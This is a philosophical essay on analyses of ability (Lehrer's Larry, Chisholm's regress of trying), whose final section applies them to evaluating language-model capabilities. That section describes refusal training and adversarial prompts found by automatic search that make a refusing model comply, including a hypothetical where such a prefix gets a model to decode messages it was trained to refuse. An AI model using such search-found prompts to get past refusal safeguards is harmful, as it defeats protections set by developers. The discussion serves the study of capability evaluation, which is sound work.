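Larry can take a red candy given his arm and the position of the bowl, but not given his aversion as well, because he doesn't take one in any world where he has the aversion. The possibility analysis therefore fits Lehrer's judgment and explains why some people are tempted to say that Larry can but won't. It doesn't suppose that he tries, so it doesn't remove the aversion. According to the encyclopedia, the conditional analysis is arguably a special case of the possibility analysis, in which the only world that counts is the closest one where the agent tries. In Larry's case, that is a world where he has been cured of his aversion.

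Lehrer's *‘Can’ in Theory and Practice* (1976) proposed his own rule for which possible worlds count. As Sekatskaya and Schurz summarize it, a person could have done otherwise if she does otherwise in an accessible, minimally different world where she has no advantage she lacks in the actual world. Freedom from the aversion is presumably an advantage, so the rule excludes the worlds in which Larry takes a red candy and implies that he can't take one.

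It is hard to say what counts as an advantage. Someone who merely dislikes red candy might take a piece only in worlds where she has a reason to, such as a wish to please her host. If that wish is an advantage, she can't take the candy either, and people can hardly ever do what they don't want to do. If it isn't, Lehrer has to explain why gaining a wish differs from losing an aversion. Sekatskaya and Schurz find Terence Horgan's 1977 and Kittle's 2015 criticisms of Lehrer's notion persuasive, so they specify what may differ between worlds instead.

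Lehrer remained a compatibilist. *‘Can,’ Compatibilism, and Possible Worlds* (1981) reports that he claimed his possible-worlds analysis proved compatibilism true, and that other philosophers disputed this. Šuster (2012) notes in *Lehrer and the Consequence Argument* that in 1980 Lehrer still offered a conditional as sufficient for ability, though not as an analysis of it. According to this conditional, someone could have acted in a certain way if she would have done so had she preferred to and had her preferences met certain other conditions, which would have to exclude Larry.

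The possibility analysis's appeal to conversation helps explain how people talk, but it is odd in a theory of ability itself. Whether Larry can take a candy shouldn't depend on what other people are discussing. A defender can say that Larry stays the same while the meaning of "can" shifts, but the analysis doesn't settle which meaning matters when we decide whether to blame him.

The possibility analysis also seems too permissive. Mandelkern imagines a child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Hitting it on her next throw is compatible with her strength and circumstances, so the possibility analysis implies that she certainly can. But if we ask how likely it is that she can, the natural answer is 0.1%, the probability that she will hit it if she tries. A conditional analysis predicts this answer, as long as the probability of "if she tries, she will hit it" is the probability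 that she hits it given that she tries.

Anthony Kenny raised a related problem in 1975. Someone drawing from a face-down pack can pick a card that is red or black. On the possibility analysis, this means she picks a red or black card in some accessible world. The card in that world is either red or black, so either she can pick a red card or she can pick a black card. Kenny thought she could do neither on request. Some later philosophers respond by requiring success across a whole set of worlds, so that luck in one world isn't enough. Mandelkern instead rejects Kenny's judgment, holding that each claim has a 50% chance of being true and that we don't know which one is.

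Larry is still a counterexample despite these two problems, but they help explain why some philosophers still work on the conditional analysis. In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis study sentences such as "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night", which on one reading implies that he did lift it. They argue that on this reading the sentence presupposes that Luc tried. If they are right, "Larry was able to take a red candy" would be out of place on the same reading, because Larry never tried. But Lehrer's objection relies on a different reading, because it is about what people could have done when they didn't try.

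Lewis later sketched another theory in notes published after his death. Roughly, a person can do something if some basic action, such as moving her hand, would constitute doing it and there is no obstacle to her performing that action. A pathological aversion is presumably an obstacle to reaching for the candy, while an ordinary dislike isn't. Explaining this difference requires a theory of obstacles, which Lewis only began to develop.

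## Chisholm's regress of the ability to try, and ways to stop it

Larry would take a red candy if he tried, but his aversion keeps him from trying, so he can't take one. An obvious repair to the conditional analysis is that someone can do a thing if and only if she *can try to do it* and would do it if she tried. This excludes Larry, but it uses "can" to explain "can". Chisholm argued in 1964 that the conditional doesn't imply ability without some such addition, but it is hard to find one that doesn't raise the original question again.

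### From "would have" to "could have"

Chisholm made his argument twice that year, once in a review in *Mind* of the collected papers of J. L. Austin, who had introduced the example of the golfer's missed putt. Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, finds five objections in the review to the analysis in terms of trying, all about people who can do things they wouldn't do if they tried. In one, a man who is able to solve a puzzle starts work on it but gives up when he is called to dinner. In another, someone fails because he doesn't try hard enough. In a third, a golfer has just landed his ball on a certain spot, which shows that he could, but he would almost certainly have missed if he had aimed at it.

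These three cases are only limited objections to the analysis. A defender can require that the attempt be wholehearted and not cut short, which answers the cases of the puzzle-solver and the half-hearted man. Kittle adds that the golfer is a counterexample only if he doesn't know how he got the ball there. If he knew that he always hits two meters wide, he would aim two meters to the side, and that would be a way of trying to land the ball on the spot.

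Chisholm's more serious argument is that the conditional can be true of people who lack the ability. Kittle reports a version of it in the review, and Chisholm gave it again in a lecture at the University of Kansas that April. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, considers a man who has shot someone, and compares three statements about him:

- (a) He could have done otherwise.
- (b) If he had chosen to do otherwise, he would have done otherwise.
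- (c) He could have chosen to do otherwise.

Moore had claimed that (a) means the same as (b). But suppose that the murderer could not have chosen to hold his fire. Then (b) may still be true, since his finger would have stayed still if he had chosen differently, but this makes no difference to what he could have done. According to Chisholm, we can't infer (a) from (b) unless we can also assert (c). He remarks that "tried", "decided" or "undertaken" would do as well as "chosen", so the argument also applies to the later versions of the analysis.

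Chisholm explained the gap with two medieval terms. The *actus imperatus* is the willed act, such as firing a gun, and the *actus elicitus* is the willing itself. The conditional concerns whether the man's acts follow his will, but Chisholm thought the problem of freedom was whether the man was free to will what he did.

The argument shows only that (b) isn't enough for (a). To argue that (c) is false in a deterministic world, Chisholm relied on a separate comparison. He claimed that if a man's beliefs and desires caused him to shoot, he was no more responsible than a badly built dam that gives way in a flood. A compatibilist can reject this comparison because dams don't deliberate, but still has to say what makes (c) true.

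Kittle sets out a corrected version of the argument, which Chisholm gave to Bruce Aune after misstating it in print. Applied to Larry, it goes as follows:

1. If Larry had chosen to take a red candy, he would have taken one.
2. He would not have taken one without choosing to.
3. He could not have chosen to take one.
4. Therefore, he could not have taken one.

Statements 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and the second and third imply the fourth. So the first can't imply that Larry could have taken a candy. This argument works only if the second statement means that Larry has no way of taking a candy without choosing to. If it meant only that he wouldn't have taken one without choosing to, it wouldn't rule out that he could have taken one by accident.

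Aune objected in 1967 to the step from "he could not have chosen" to "he could not have done it". He granted that the step is valid for some meanings of "could not", but denied that all of those meanings matter to freedom. Suppose a woman chooses to work for another hour, and her choice is causally sufficient for her working. Given that choice, it is impossible for her to do anything else, yet this hardly makes her unfree. Kittle replies that her case differs from Larry's because she controlled the choice that ruled out the alternatives, whereas Larry's aversion rules out the choice itself. Aune's example shows that some kinds of impossibility don't make a person unfree, but gives no reason to think that Larry's is one of them.

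### Three rounds

In the lecture Chisholm stops at (c) and doesn't mention a regress. White (1973), in *Positive Freedom, Negative Freedom, and Possibility*, notes that Moore himself wavered over adding (c) in 1912 and made it part of his view in 1942. In 1912 Moore also suggested that people often would have chosen differently if they had chosen to choose differently, which is a second conditional like the first.

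Kittle writes of a "vicious regress" when discussing another of Moore's wordings, "he could have, if he had chosen". The word "could" appears again in the phrase that is supposed to explain it, so the analysis applies to that phrase too. Austin doubted that this wording expressed a condition. He compared it to telling a guest that there are biscuits on the sideboard if he wants them, when the biscuits are there whether he wants them or not.

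Adding "and she can try" leads to a similar series. Louise, for example, lost consciousness an hour ago and is otherwise perfectly fit. Can she sit up? The revised analysis gives the following answers:

1. Louise can sit up if and only if she would sit up if she tried, and she can try to sit up.
2. She can try to sit up if and only if she would try if she tried to try, and she can try to try to sit up.
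3. She can try to try to sit up if and only if she would try to try if she tried to try to try, and she can try to try to try to sit up.

Write X for sitting up, T for "trying to", and W(X) for the conditional "if she tried to X, she would X". After three rounds the analysis comes to this:

Can(X) = W(X) and W(TX) and W(TTX) and Can(TTTX)

Every further round adds another conditional and leaves another "can" at the end.

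The extra conditionals sometimes make a difference. A woman on a high diving board might want to jump, count to three and stay where she is. We would naturally say that she tried to get herself to try, and failed. The second-round conditional is then false of her, so the analysis correctly implies that she can't jump, even if she would have jumped had she tried.

Louise is harder to exclude. In the closest world where she tries to try to sit up, she is conscious, so she tries and succeeds. The same is true however many times we repeat "try", so all the conditionals are true of her. The analysis then implies that she can sit up if she can try, that she can try if she can try to try, and so on. Even with every conditional settled, this is consistent both with her being able to do all of these things and with her being able to do none of them. Under the analysis, one false conditional is enough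 to imply that someone lacks an ability, but we can't establish that someone has an ability without an independent answer to one of the questions about "can".

### When an endless series is harmless

Some endless series are harmless. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on. This is harmless because the first statement doesn't depend on the others. Snow is white because of how it reflects light, and the other statements follow from that.

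Likewise, it is harmless that a healthy woman who can sit up can also try to sit up, and can try to try. The trouble comes from using the second ability to explain the first and the third to explain the second. This is like a man who promises to repay a loan as soon as his brother repays him, while the brother is waiting for a cousin to repay him, the cousin for a friend, and so on without end. Each promise is clear, but together they give no reason to think anyone in the line has any money.

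A defender therefore has to stop at some "can" and explain it in another way. Kittle describes a test that van Inwagen proposed for any such attempt. If we write the last "can" as "CAN" to mark its special meaning, then "Larry CAN try" must imply that Larry can try in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, some people who CAN try will be unable to try in the ordinary sense, and they will be counterexamples just as Larry was. If CAN passes the test, one might wonder why the defender doesn't use it to explain the original "can" directly.

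### No sufficient cause

The condition that Chisholm himself added to the conditional contains no second "can". In full, the definition in *He could have done otherwise* (1967) is that making A happen at a later time t′ is directly in someone's power at time t if two conditions hold:

- (a) there is some event X such that, if he undertook at t to make X happen, this would cause A to happen at t′;
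- (b) nothing at t is causally sufficient for his *not* undertaking at t to make X happen.

Clause (a) is roughly the conditional analysis, with "undertake" in place of "try". Clause (b) serves the same purpose as "and he can try", but it is about causes, so it doesn't continue the regress.

Kittle uses the case of Kasumi, whose prize phone call never comes, to argue that clause (b) is too weak. Kasumi satisfies clause (a) because she would secure the car if she tried at 1:06 to confirm her details. Kittle argues that she also satisfies clause (b), because nothing before 1:05, when the call was due, was sufficient for her not confirming. Yet her chance to claim the car depended on a draw she didn't know she had entered.

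The times in this example don't quite fit the definition. Clause (b) concerns causes at the moment of the undertaking, 1:06. By then the phone has failed to ring, and Kasumi doesn't know there is a prize to claim. That is presumably sufficient for her not trying to claim it, in which case clause (b) gives the right answer. Kittle's argument relies on the situation before 1:05, when the call was still possible.

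It's easy to construct a case that avoids this problem. Suppose Larry's aversion works by chance, so that at any moment it has a 99.99% chance of stopping him from reaching for the candy and a 0.01% chance of lapsing, in which case he reaches. At noon it didn't lapse. Nothing at noon was sufficient for his not reaching, and he would have taken a candy if he had reached, so the definition implies that taking one was in his power. But he had no more influence over whether the aversion lapsed than Kasumi had over the draw. A defender could accept that he had the power and merely failed to use it, but having a power would then be much like being lucky.

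So clause (b) fails van Inwagen's test, because something can be causally possible for people without being up to them. The clause also can't save the analysis for compatibilists, who need people to meet it in a deterministic world, though Chisholm wouldn't have minded this second problem.

White raised a different objection to combining a conditional with a possibility. He took Moore's later view to have the following form, where p is "he chose not to do it" and q is "he didn't do it":

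Necessarily (if p, then q), and possibly p.

This implies "possibly (p and q)", meaning that he might have chosen not to do it and not done it. The reverse doesn't hold, because the golfer might have tried to sink her putt and sunk it even though trying didn't guarantee that she would. White concluded that the two-part formula is stronger than "he could have", and that the simpler statement of possibility is enough.

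White reads the conditional as a claim of necessity, which is stronger than Stalnaker's reading in terms of the closest world. His point also holds on Stalnaker's reading. The golfer tries and misses in the actual world, so "if she tried, she would sink it" is false, even though it was possible for her to try and succeed. If the second "could" means only that something is possible, it is hard to say why the first shouldn't mean that too.

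### Starting from a choice or a desire

Followers of Moore can stop the series after one round by treating the ability to choose as a separate case. They then have no reason to ask whether Larry would choose to take a candy if he chose to choose.

Defenders of the trying version can't do the same, because they equate trying with acting. For them, asking whether Larry can try is the same as asking whether he can act, which the analysis was supposed to explain. Kittle therefore considers the trying version viciously circular and the choosing version only incomplete.

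Aune would have gone further and denied that choosing is something people can or can't do. He thought choices aren't voluntary actions, so the ability to act has no bearing on them. If he was right, the second "can" never needs an analysis of the same kind. But most philosophers today think choices are actions, and even an event that isn't an action can limit what someone is able to do. Larry can't take a candy without choosing to, so if no such choice can occur in him, he can't take one, whether or not choices are actions.

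Desires look like a better place to stop the regress. Van Inwagen observed that wanting something isn't an action, and that people sometimes do things they have no particular desire to do. If he is right, someone who can't want to do a thing may still be able to do it, so the defender doesn't have to add "and she can want to".

In reply, Kittle distinguishes two senses of "want". In the ordinary sense, someone may want fudge every day but usually not eat it because it is unhealthy. "If she wanted fudge, she would eat it" is then false, and the analysis absurdly implies that she can't eat fudge. A defender could avoid this by using "want" to mean "want all things considered". But in that sense people arguably always want to do what they intentionally do, so someone who can't want to do a thing can't do it. The defender then has to explain what it is to be able to want something, just as they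 previously had to explain what it is to be able to try.

Van Inwagen also noticed that acquiring a desire can bring other changes with it. Smith, who is in a coma, would get out of bed if he wanted to, because he would have to be awake to want to. Van Inwagen proposed to exclude such cases by requiring that the desire not logically guarantee any advantage that the person actually lacks. This excludes Smith's desire, which guarantees that he is awake, but allows a desire to go to New York that leads someone to buy a plane ticket, because the desire doesn't guarantee the ticket and she gets it by acting. The requirement doesn't help with someone who can't form the all-things-considered desire for some reason other than being unconscious.

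### Trying to try

Perhaps the series never starts, because trying to try to sit up is just trying to sit up. The woman on the diving board seems to be an exception, but in most cases it is hard to say what trying to try would be, other than trying.

Suppose, then, that the two are always the same. In the notation above, TTX is TX. The second conditional, W(TX), now says "if she tried to sit up, she would try to sit up", which is true of everyone. The second round becomes:

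Louise can try to sit up if and only if she would try if she tried, and she can try to sit up.

Since the first half is trivially true, this amounts to the claim that she can try if and only if she can try, so the analysis is now circular instead of leading to an endless series.

A defender might drop the last clause and apply the original conditional analysis to trying. Then Louise can try to sit up if and only if she would try if she tried. The right-hand side contains no "can", so the regress stops, but the analysis now implies that everybody can try to do anything, including that Louise can try to sit up while she is unconscious and that Larry can try to take a red candy.

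Kearl and Wallace make a related complaint about what they call "cheap tryings". On the act conditional analysis, someone can try to do a thing if there is a practically available action such that, if she tried that action, she would try to do the thing. Trying to fix the fridge is trivially a way of trying to fix the fridge, so if trying to fix it is among the available actions, she can try to fix it.

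Mandelkern and his co-authors acknowledge that this may make trying too easy. They worry mainly about sentences such as "I can't fix the fridge, but I can try to", which some people find odd. They argue that such sentences aren't contradictory and that the oddness comes from how people use them in conversation. That is a reasonable defense of the sentences, but it doesn't explain why an action is on the list for one person but not for another, which is what we need to know about Larry.

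### Basic actions

People do many things by doing other things. Someone lets in the cat by opening a door, and opens the door by pulling a handle. Philosophers call an action *basic* if the agent doesn't do it by doing anything else. Kearl and Wallace's examples are raising an arm above one's head and deciding where to go for lunch. If every action begins with a basic one, a defender of the conditional analysis can use conditionals to explain the more complicated abilities and take the ability to perform basic actions as given.

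In his lecture, Chisholm ends the series at a similar point. He starts from Aristotle's example, in which a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. Muscles move the hand, and events in the brain move the muscles. Chisholm thought that at least one of those brain events has no other event as its cause. The man causes it, and there is nothing he does to cause it. Chisholm called this *immanent causation*, and he called the causation of one event by another *transeunt causation*.

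Chisholm expected readers to ask how a man causing an event differs from the event just happening. He answered that ordinary causation raises the same question, because it is equally hard to say how a flood causing a dam to break differs from the flood coming and the dam then breaking. This doesn't make immanent causation any clearer, but Chisholm was open about what he was leaving unexplained.

Kearl and Wallace think that defenders of conditional analyses have been less open. Those analyses were meant to explain ability in terms of something less puzzling, and a theory that takes basic abilities for granted doesn't do that. Kearl and Wallace compare such a theory to a theory of rationality that leaves out what justifies our most basic beliefs. The disagreement in the free will debate is also about what someone can do at the most basic level. Compatibilists who assume that Anna could have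 made a basic movement she didn't make are assuming what their opponents deny.

They make the same objection to Lewis's late theory of basic actions and obstacles, where an obstacle is something that would prevent an action even if circumstances were a little different. When the action is itself basic, some basic action would trivially constitute doing it, since deciding to take a putt is a way of deciding to take it. The theory then requires only that there be no obstacles, so being able to decide is just not being robustly prevented from deciding.

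Kearl and Wallace consider saying more about basic actions by using Vihvelin's account of trying. On that account, to try is to acquire an intention that has effects, so someone is able to try if there is no obstacle to her acquiring one. They object that people can acquire such intentions without doing anything, so the account still leaves out what makes trying an action.

Another difficulty is that people seem to exercise some abilities without trying to. Kearl and Wallace take from Barbara Vetter the idea that people do some spontaneous and graceful things only when they aren't trying. A skilled running back sees a gap in the defense and goes through it, and an improv performer accepts her partner's suggestion without deciding to. If they count as trying without being aware of it, then trying takes so little that it is doubtful a theory of ability could be based on it.

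The complaint about basic abilities is strongest against anyone who claims to have explained ability completely, since a theory can leave something unexplained and still be useful. Given that Susie can press the elevator's buttons, the conditional explains why she can get to the second floor even though someone has crossed the wires. Larry and Louise are a problem for the conditional analysis because they can't take the first step, and a theory that takes that step for granted doesn't cover them.

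### Accepting the circle

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan want to describe how "can" works in sentences, not to explain ability in other terms, so their description can be informative even if it uses the notion of ability. Their account has the advantage of also covering sentences about what people "cannot but" do, such as "Lara cannot but eat another cookie". On their analysis, this is true if Lara would eat another cookie whichever of her available actions she tried.

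The simple conditional analysis wrongly implies that someone cannot but do a thing if she would do it even if she tried not to. Kearl and Wallace repeat an example in which Jack is in an elevator whose "1" button goes to the basement and whose "B" button goes to the first floor. If he tried not to go to the first floor, he would press "B" and end up there. If he tried not to go to the basement, he would press "1" and end up there. The analysis therefore implies both that he cannot but go to the first floor and that he cannot but go to the basement, which can't both be true. On the account of Mandelkern and colleagues, neither is true, because pressing either button is an available action and the buttons lead to different floors.

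This account is an improvement despite its circularity. Jack can obviously press either button, so we don't need a theory of what he is able to try. We do need one for Larry, because the account depends on what he is able to try. On its objective reading, all the relevant facts about the agent's situation determine which actions are available. Kearl and Wallace accept that this reading gives the right result for a woman who doesn't know she has a phobia, since her phobia is one of those facts. But the relevant facts also include what she is able to try, so the theory is correct about her because we have already specified that.

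Kittle also doubts that a notion as flexible as availability tells us much about ability. People also use "can" and "able to" for things without minds, as when they say that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction or that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that their account can cover such sentences if availability takes different forms in different contexts. But asteroids don't make decisions, so the theory needs to say what makes an action available to one.

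One can also give up the conditional and accept that ability has no explanation in simpler terms. Kearl and Wallace favor views of this kind. John Maier starts from *options*, actions that are open to the agent, and explains abilities in terms of them. Vetter treats abilities and dispositions as two kinds of *potentiality*. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are disposed to wash their hands every five minutes. Vetter isn't, but like them she has both the potentiality and the ability to do it, and she thinks it would be odd to treat the potentiality and the ability as entirely distinct properties. On both views, conditionals such as "she would sit up if she tried" are true because of what people are able to do. Kearl and Wallace say that conditional analyses explain in the wrong direction.

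### Kittle's dilemma

Kittle's dilemma about practical availability applies to any condition a defender adds to the conditional. Either the condition fails to capture what it is to be able to try, which allows new counterexamples, or it succeeds and makes the conditional unnecessary. The second possibility depends on the claim that trying is just acting, which would make an account of being able to try an account of every ability.

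The first half of the dilemma describes Chisholm's 1967 clause well, at least in a world where some things happen by chance. The second half is less secure. A weightlifter can try to lift a 300-kilogram bar, but she can't lift it. We can't learn this limit from an account of her ability to try unless the account also works for actions that can fail once they are under way. Suppose the account says that someone is able to act if nothing prevents her. This may be adequate for starting to throw a dart, which a child can do whenever she likes. But it is too permissive for hitting the bullseye, like the possibility analysis, because nothing prevents a lucky throw. To say how likely the child is to hit the bullseye, we still need to know what would happen if she tried.

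So the conditional can still be useful even if somebody finds an adequate account of trying. It connects an attempt with its result, which is usually what people want to know about a weightlifter or a child throwing a dart. But it presupposes that the person can make the attempt, and that was the only thing in doubt in Larry's case.

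## The two objections applied to language models

To apply the conditional analysis to language models, we first have to say what counts as a model trying. Harding and Sharadin offer an account that doesn't require models to have intentions or a will. They reach it by criticizing a simpler view with no conditional in it, which they think most people who build and test models hold.

### Success under some conditions

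On the simpler view, one favorable set of background conditions is enough:

M can do X if and only if there are background conditions B under which M reliably does X across queries.

This is close to the possibility analysis but also requires reliability. Its advantage is that a bad prompt doesn't count against the model. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may get some wrong in a badly lit room, but the bad light doesn't take away his ability. Cognitive scientists call this the difference between competence and performance. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin on how often evaluators ignore this difference by treating good test results as proof of competence and bad ones as proof that competence is missing.

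The problem with the simpler view is that a model can succeed by coincidence. Kevin might have memorized which of the test vases are genuine, or he might be picking out worn vases when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from premises. BERT owed much of its score to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples the researchers wrote so that the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

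Harding and Sharadin's simplest examples are about addition. In one, a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. In another, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to produce 57.

The first trick is a serious problem for the simpler view, which allows any background conditions. A tester could write a separate prompt for each query and include the right answer in it. Any model that can repeat a number would then count as able to add, and to do any other calculation whose results the tester knows.

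### Trying without a will

Harding and Sharadin exclude these cases by adding a conditional:

A language model M can do X if and only if there are background conditions B under which this conditional holds reliably across queries: if being directed at X best explains M's output, then M succeeds at X.

They call the "if" part "trying" for convenience, and say it doesn't matter whether it really counts as trying. Other work on testing models has since adopted the shorter version, which says that a model can do what it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives this as the philosophical definition of a capability.

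An explanation in terms of a goal is a good one, on this account, if it predicts how the output would have differed had the input been different. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a test with two conditions. The output should change when the tester changes the query, and stay the same when the tester changes only the wording. In the addition examples the model's original answer is always 57, and these are the answers to expect after each change:

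| Original prompt | 24 in place of 23 | "plus" in place of "+" |
|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | A random number | A random number |

Only the first row passes. In the second row, the answer doesn't depend on the numbers, and in the third, it is liable to change even when the numbers stay the same.

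A model can also pass the test but fail at the task. If it answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the question is worded, it is trying to add and getting the wrong answer.

The first condition needs a small qualification. A model that adds will also answer 57 to 24 + 33, so the tester should choose changes that alter the correct answer. A model that multiplies would still pass, because its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording. The tester can catch it with 24 + 33, where the sum stays at 57 but the product goes from 782 to 792. Harding and Sharadin point out more generally that testers have to look for changes for which the rival explanations predict different answers.

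They also accept that the test has limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input changes the right output, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. Two explanations may also predict the same outputs for every input, in which case researchers would have to examine the computation inside the model.

Harding and Sharadin propose scoring a model only on the outputs that are attempts at the task. A model that refuses 50 of 100 queries and correctly answers 48 of the other 50 would score 96% rather than 48%. This lets them separate two effects a prompt can have. Placing a few solved examples before the query makes the model more likely to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

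In their view, refusal training mostly affects the first of these. The model tries to write hate speech far less often, but would write it just as well if it tried. They recommend reporting separately how often a model tries. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues more generally that capabilities alone don't predict behavior. For instance, a system that communicates extremely well but has little tendency to manipulate people is less likely to persuade them.

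### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin then raise a Lehrer case of their own. Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt, however adversarial, ever got the model to attempt hate speech. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and then their analysis implies that it still has the ability.

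They add that they aren't sure this conditional is definitely true or false, given how little they mean by "trying". They have good reason for doubt, because evaluating the conditional means supposing that the model tries, and something must be different for that to happen. Changing the prompt isn't enough, since no prompt gets this model to try. A lucky draw of tokens might produce a hateful sentence, but that would no more be an attempt than picking 57 at random is an attempt to add.

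The only thing left to vary is the model's parameters. The most similar parameters that would produce attempts are presumably those from before the refusal training, or from partway through it. But Harding and Sharadin count a model with different parameters as a different model. So either the conditional is about what some other model would do, or this model cannot possibly try and the conditional is vacuously true. Larry's case is different because he would still be the same person if he lost his aversion and took a red candy.

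The conditional could instead be about the outputs the model actually produces, as in Harding and Sharadin's testing procedure. Once the tester discards the refusals, no outputs are left, so no attempt has failed. But UNIFORM, the program that draws every token at random, never tries to add, so it would count as able to add if having no failed attempts were enough.

Harding and Sharadin warn that results are less reliable when few attempts remain. The definition could also require a decent number of attempts. It would then correctly imply that the perfectly trained model can't produce hate speech and that UNIFORM can't add. But the definition would then be that there are background conditions under which the model often tries to do X and usually succeeds. This is the simpler view with the coincidences removed, and its results depend just as heavily on which background conditions count.

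Harding and Sharadin illustrate the problem with a woman who can dance, but not by trying to, because trying makes her nervous and she flails. Like David, who can breathe normally except when he tries to, she has the ability but would fail if she tried. The perfectly trained model is the opposite case, since it would supposedly succeed if it tried but lacks the ability.

The analysis is too strict for the dancer and too lenient for the model that never attempts hate speech, so the two cases also need opposite repairs. The dancer's case could be repaired by allowing her to try something else, such as following her partner. A model might be like her if it got sums wrong when asked to add but right when asked to write a shop receipt.

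### Availability as probability

Harding and Sharadin suggest the act conditional analysis of Mandelkern and colleagues as a repair. It lets the agent try some other action, which handles the case of the dancer, and it requires that action to be practically available, which is meant to handle the case of the model that never tries.

For people, practical availability is roughly a matter of what they could reasonably decide on. Since a language model may not decide anything, Harding and Sharadin propose to use probability:

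availability of action a = Σ p(y | x, B)

Here x is the input, B is the set of background conditions, and the sum runs over every output y that would count as doing a. Suppose three possible replies to some prompt count as insults, with probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5%. Insulting the user then has an availability of 3.5%. Lifting a chair has an availability of zero, since no text counts as lifting one.

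This gives the right answer about the perfectly trained model. Outputs that would count as hate speech have negligible probability under every prompt, so the action isn't available and the model can't perform it.

But this kind of availability comes in degrees, while an ability claim has to be judged true or false. The standard formula for token probabilities never gives exactly zero, so nearly anything that can be done in text is available to some tiny degree, unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely tokens. Someone therefore has to choose a cutoff. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which defines capability by a model's probability of producing a correct solution, puts the line for practical impossibility at about 2.3%, roughly the highest success rate still compatible with no successes in 128 samples. Harding and Sharadin think the right threshold varies with the task.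 For example, we may be concerned if a model produces hate speech in even one situation.

A harder problem is that people can do many things that they are very unlikely to do. Mandelkern and colleagues point out that Susie, a small child who speaks English, can say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, though the probability that she will is close to zero. A language model asked for a soup recipe is equally unlikely to reply with a sonnet about tax law, but this doesn't show that it can't write one, since nobody asked it to.

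So the probability has to be the one the model assigns to the action under a suitable prompt. Harding and Sharadin's proposal allows for this because it makes availability relative to the input and background conditions. The sonnet is readily available after a request for one but hardly available after a request for a recipe.

### Who can supply the prompt

This works well for sonnets because the suitable prompt is obvious. It works much less well for a model that refuses every request in ordinary language but complies when the request includes a string of gibberish found by automatic search. The action is almost unavailable under ordinary prompts but highly available under the optimized one. Since the definition requires only *some* background conditions, the model counts as able to do the task because of the optimized prompt alone.

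A defender who finds this too generous could count only prompts that are themselves available. Harding and Sharadin don't pursue this, but it leads straight to a version of Chisholm's regress:

1. The model can do X if and only if there is an available prompt under which it is likely to try to do X, and it would succeed if it tried.
2. A prompt is available if and only if somebody can produce it.
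3. Somebody can produce it if and only if she would produce it if she tried, and she can try.

The third line is the old conditional analysis, with Chisholm's addition, applied to a person. The model's parameters determine how likely each output is after a given prompt, but not how likely anyone is to enter that prompt. Deciding what the model can do therefore requires deciding what a person can do.

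In one respect this regress is less troubling than Larry's. Nobody seriously doubts that an engineer can start a search program, just as nobody doubts that someone in an elevator can press the buttons, so we can stop there without a theory of what it is to be able to try. But whether the model can do X then depends on who is prompting it. An engineer who has the model's parameters and a week of computing time can produce prompts that someone typing into a chat window will never come across. By the first line, the same model can do X when we have the engineer in mind but can't when we have the chat user in mind.

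A machine's abilities can involve a person. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" is about what would happen if its operator loaded it and pressed "up". Mandelkern (2024) supports this in *Ability vs. control* with a judgment about probability. If there is a 30% chance that the cord will snap when someone puts three thousand pounds in the elevator, it seems 70% likely that the elevator is able to carry that much. This probability depends on what would happen if someone loaded the elevator, even though the sentence doesn't mention such a person.

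Kittle objects that this reading doesn't cover every case, since an asteroid can cause a mass extinction even if no human could bring that about. But a language model isn't much like an asteroid, because it produces nothing until it gets an input, usually from a person or a program that a person set up.

One could resist the regress by comparing the model to a fragile glass. Kasirzadeh and McGeer's *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* discusses criteria for distinguishing the dispositions of objects, such as fragility, from the abilities of agents. A glass in a locked vault is still fragile, even if nobody is in a position to strike it. If a model's capabilities are like fragility, and the prompt is like the blow, then a model that would decode a message under a certain prompt could decode it even if nobody ever found that prompt.

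This is a fair defense of Harding and Sharadin's unrestricted definition, but its comparison with fragility is incomplete. Almost any object will break if something hits it hard enough. We call a glass fragile, but not an anvil, because a light blow is enough to break the glass. To use the comparison, we would need to know which prompts are like light blows, but the definition requires only that some prompt works.

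Even for one person, "can produce this prompt" has two senses, as "can turn on the autopilot" did for Jim, who didn't know which of his ten buttons would do it. He can turn it on in the sense that he can press the right button, but in another sense he probably can't, because he doesn't know which button that is.

Someone prompting a language model is in a similar position but has far more options. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different prompts of 20 tokens. She can type any of them, so in the first sense she can get the model to do anything that one of them would make it do. But if only a few prompts produce a given behavior and she has no way of finding out which, she can't get the model to do it in the second sense.

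### Ten thousand refusals

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to decode messages in a simple cipher. Testers try 10,000 natural prompts, each with a different message, and the model refuses every time. Then a search program finds a string of gibberish to place before the request. The testers run this optimized prompt with 100 new messages. The model decodes 95 correctly, gets two wrong and refuses three.

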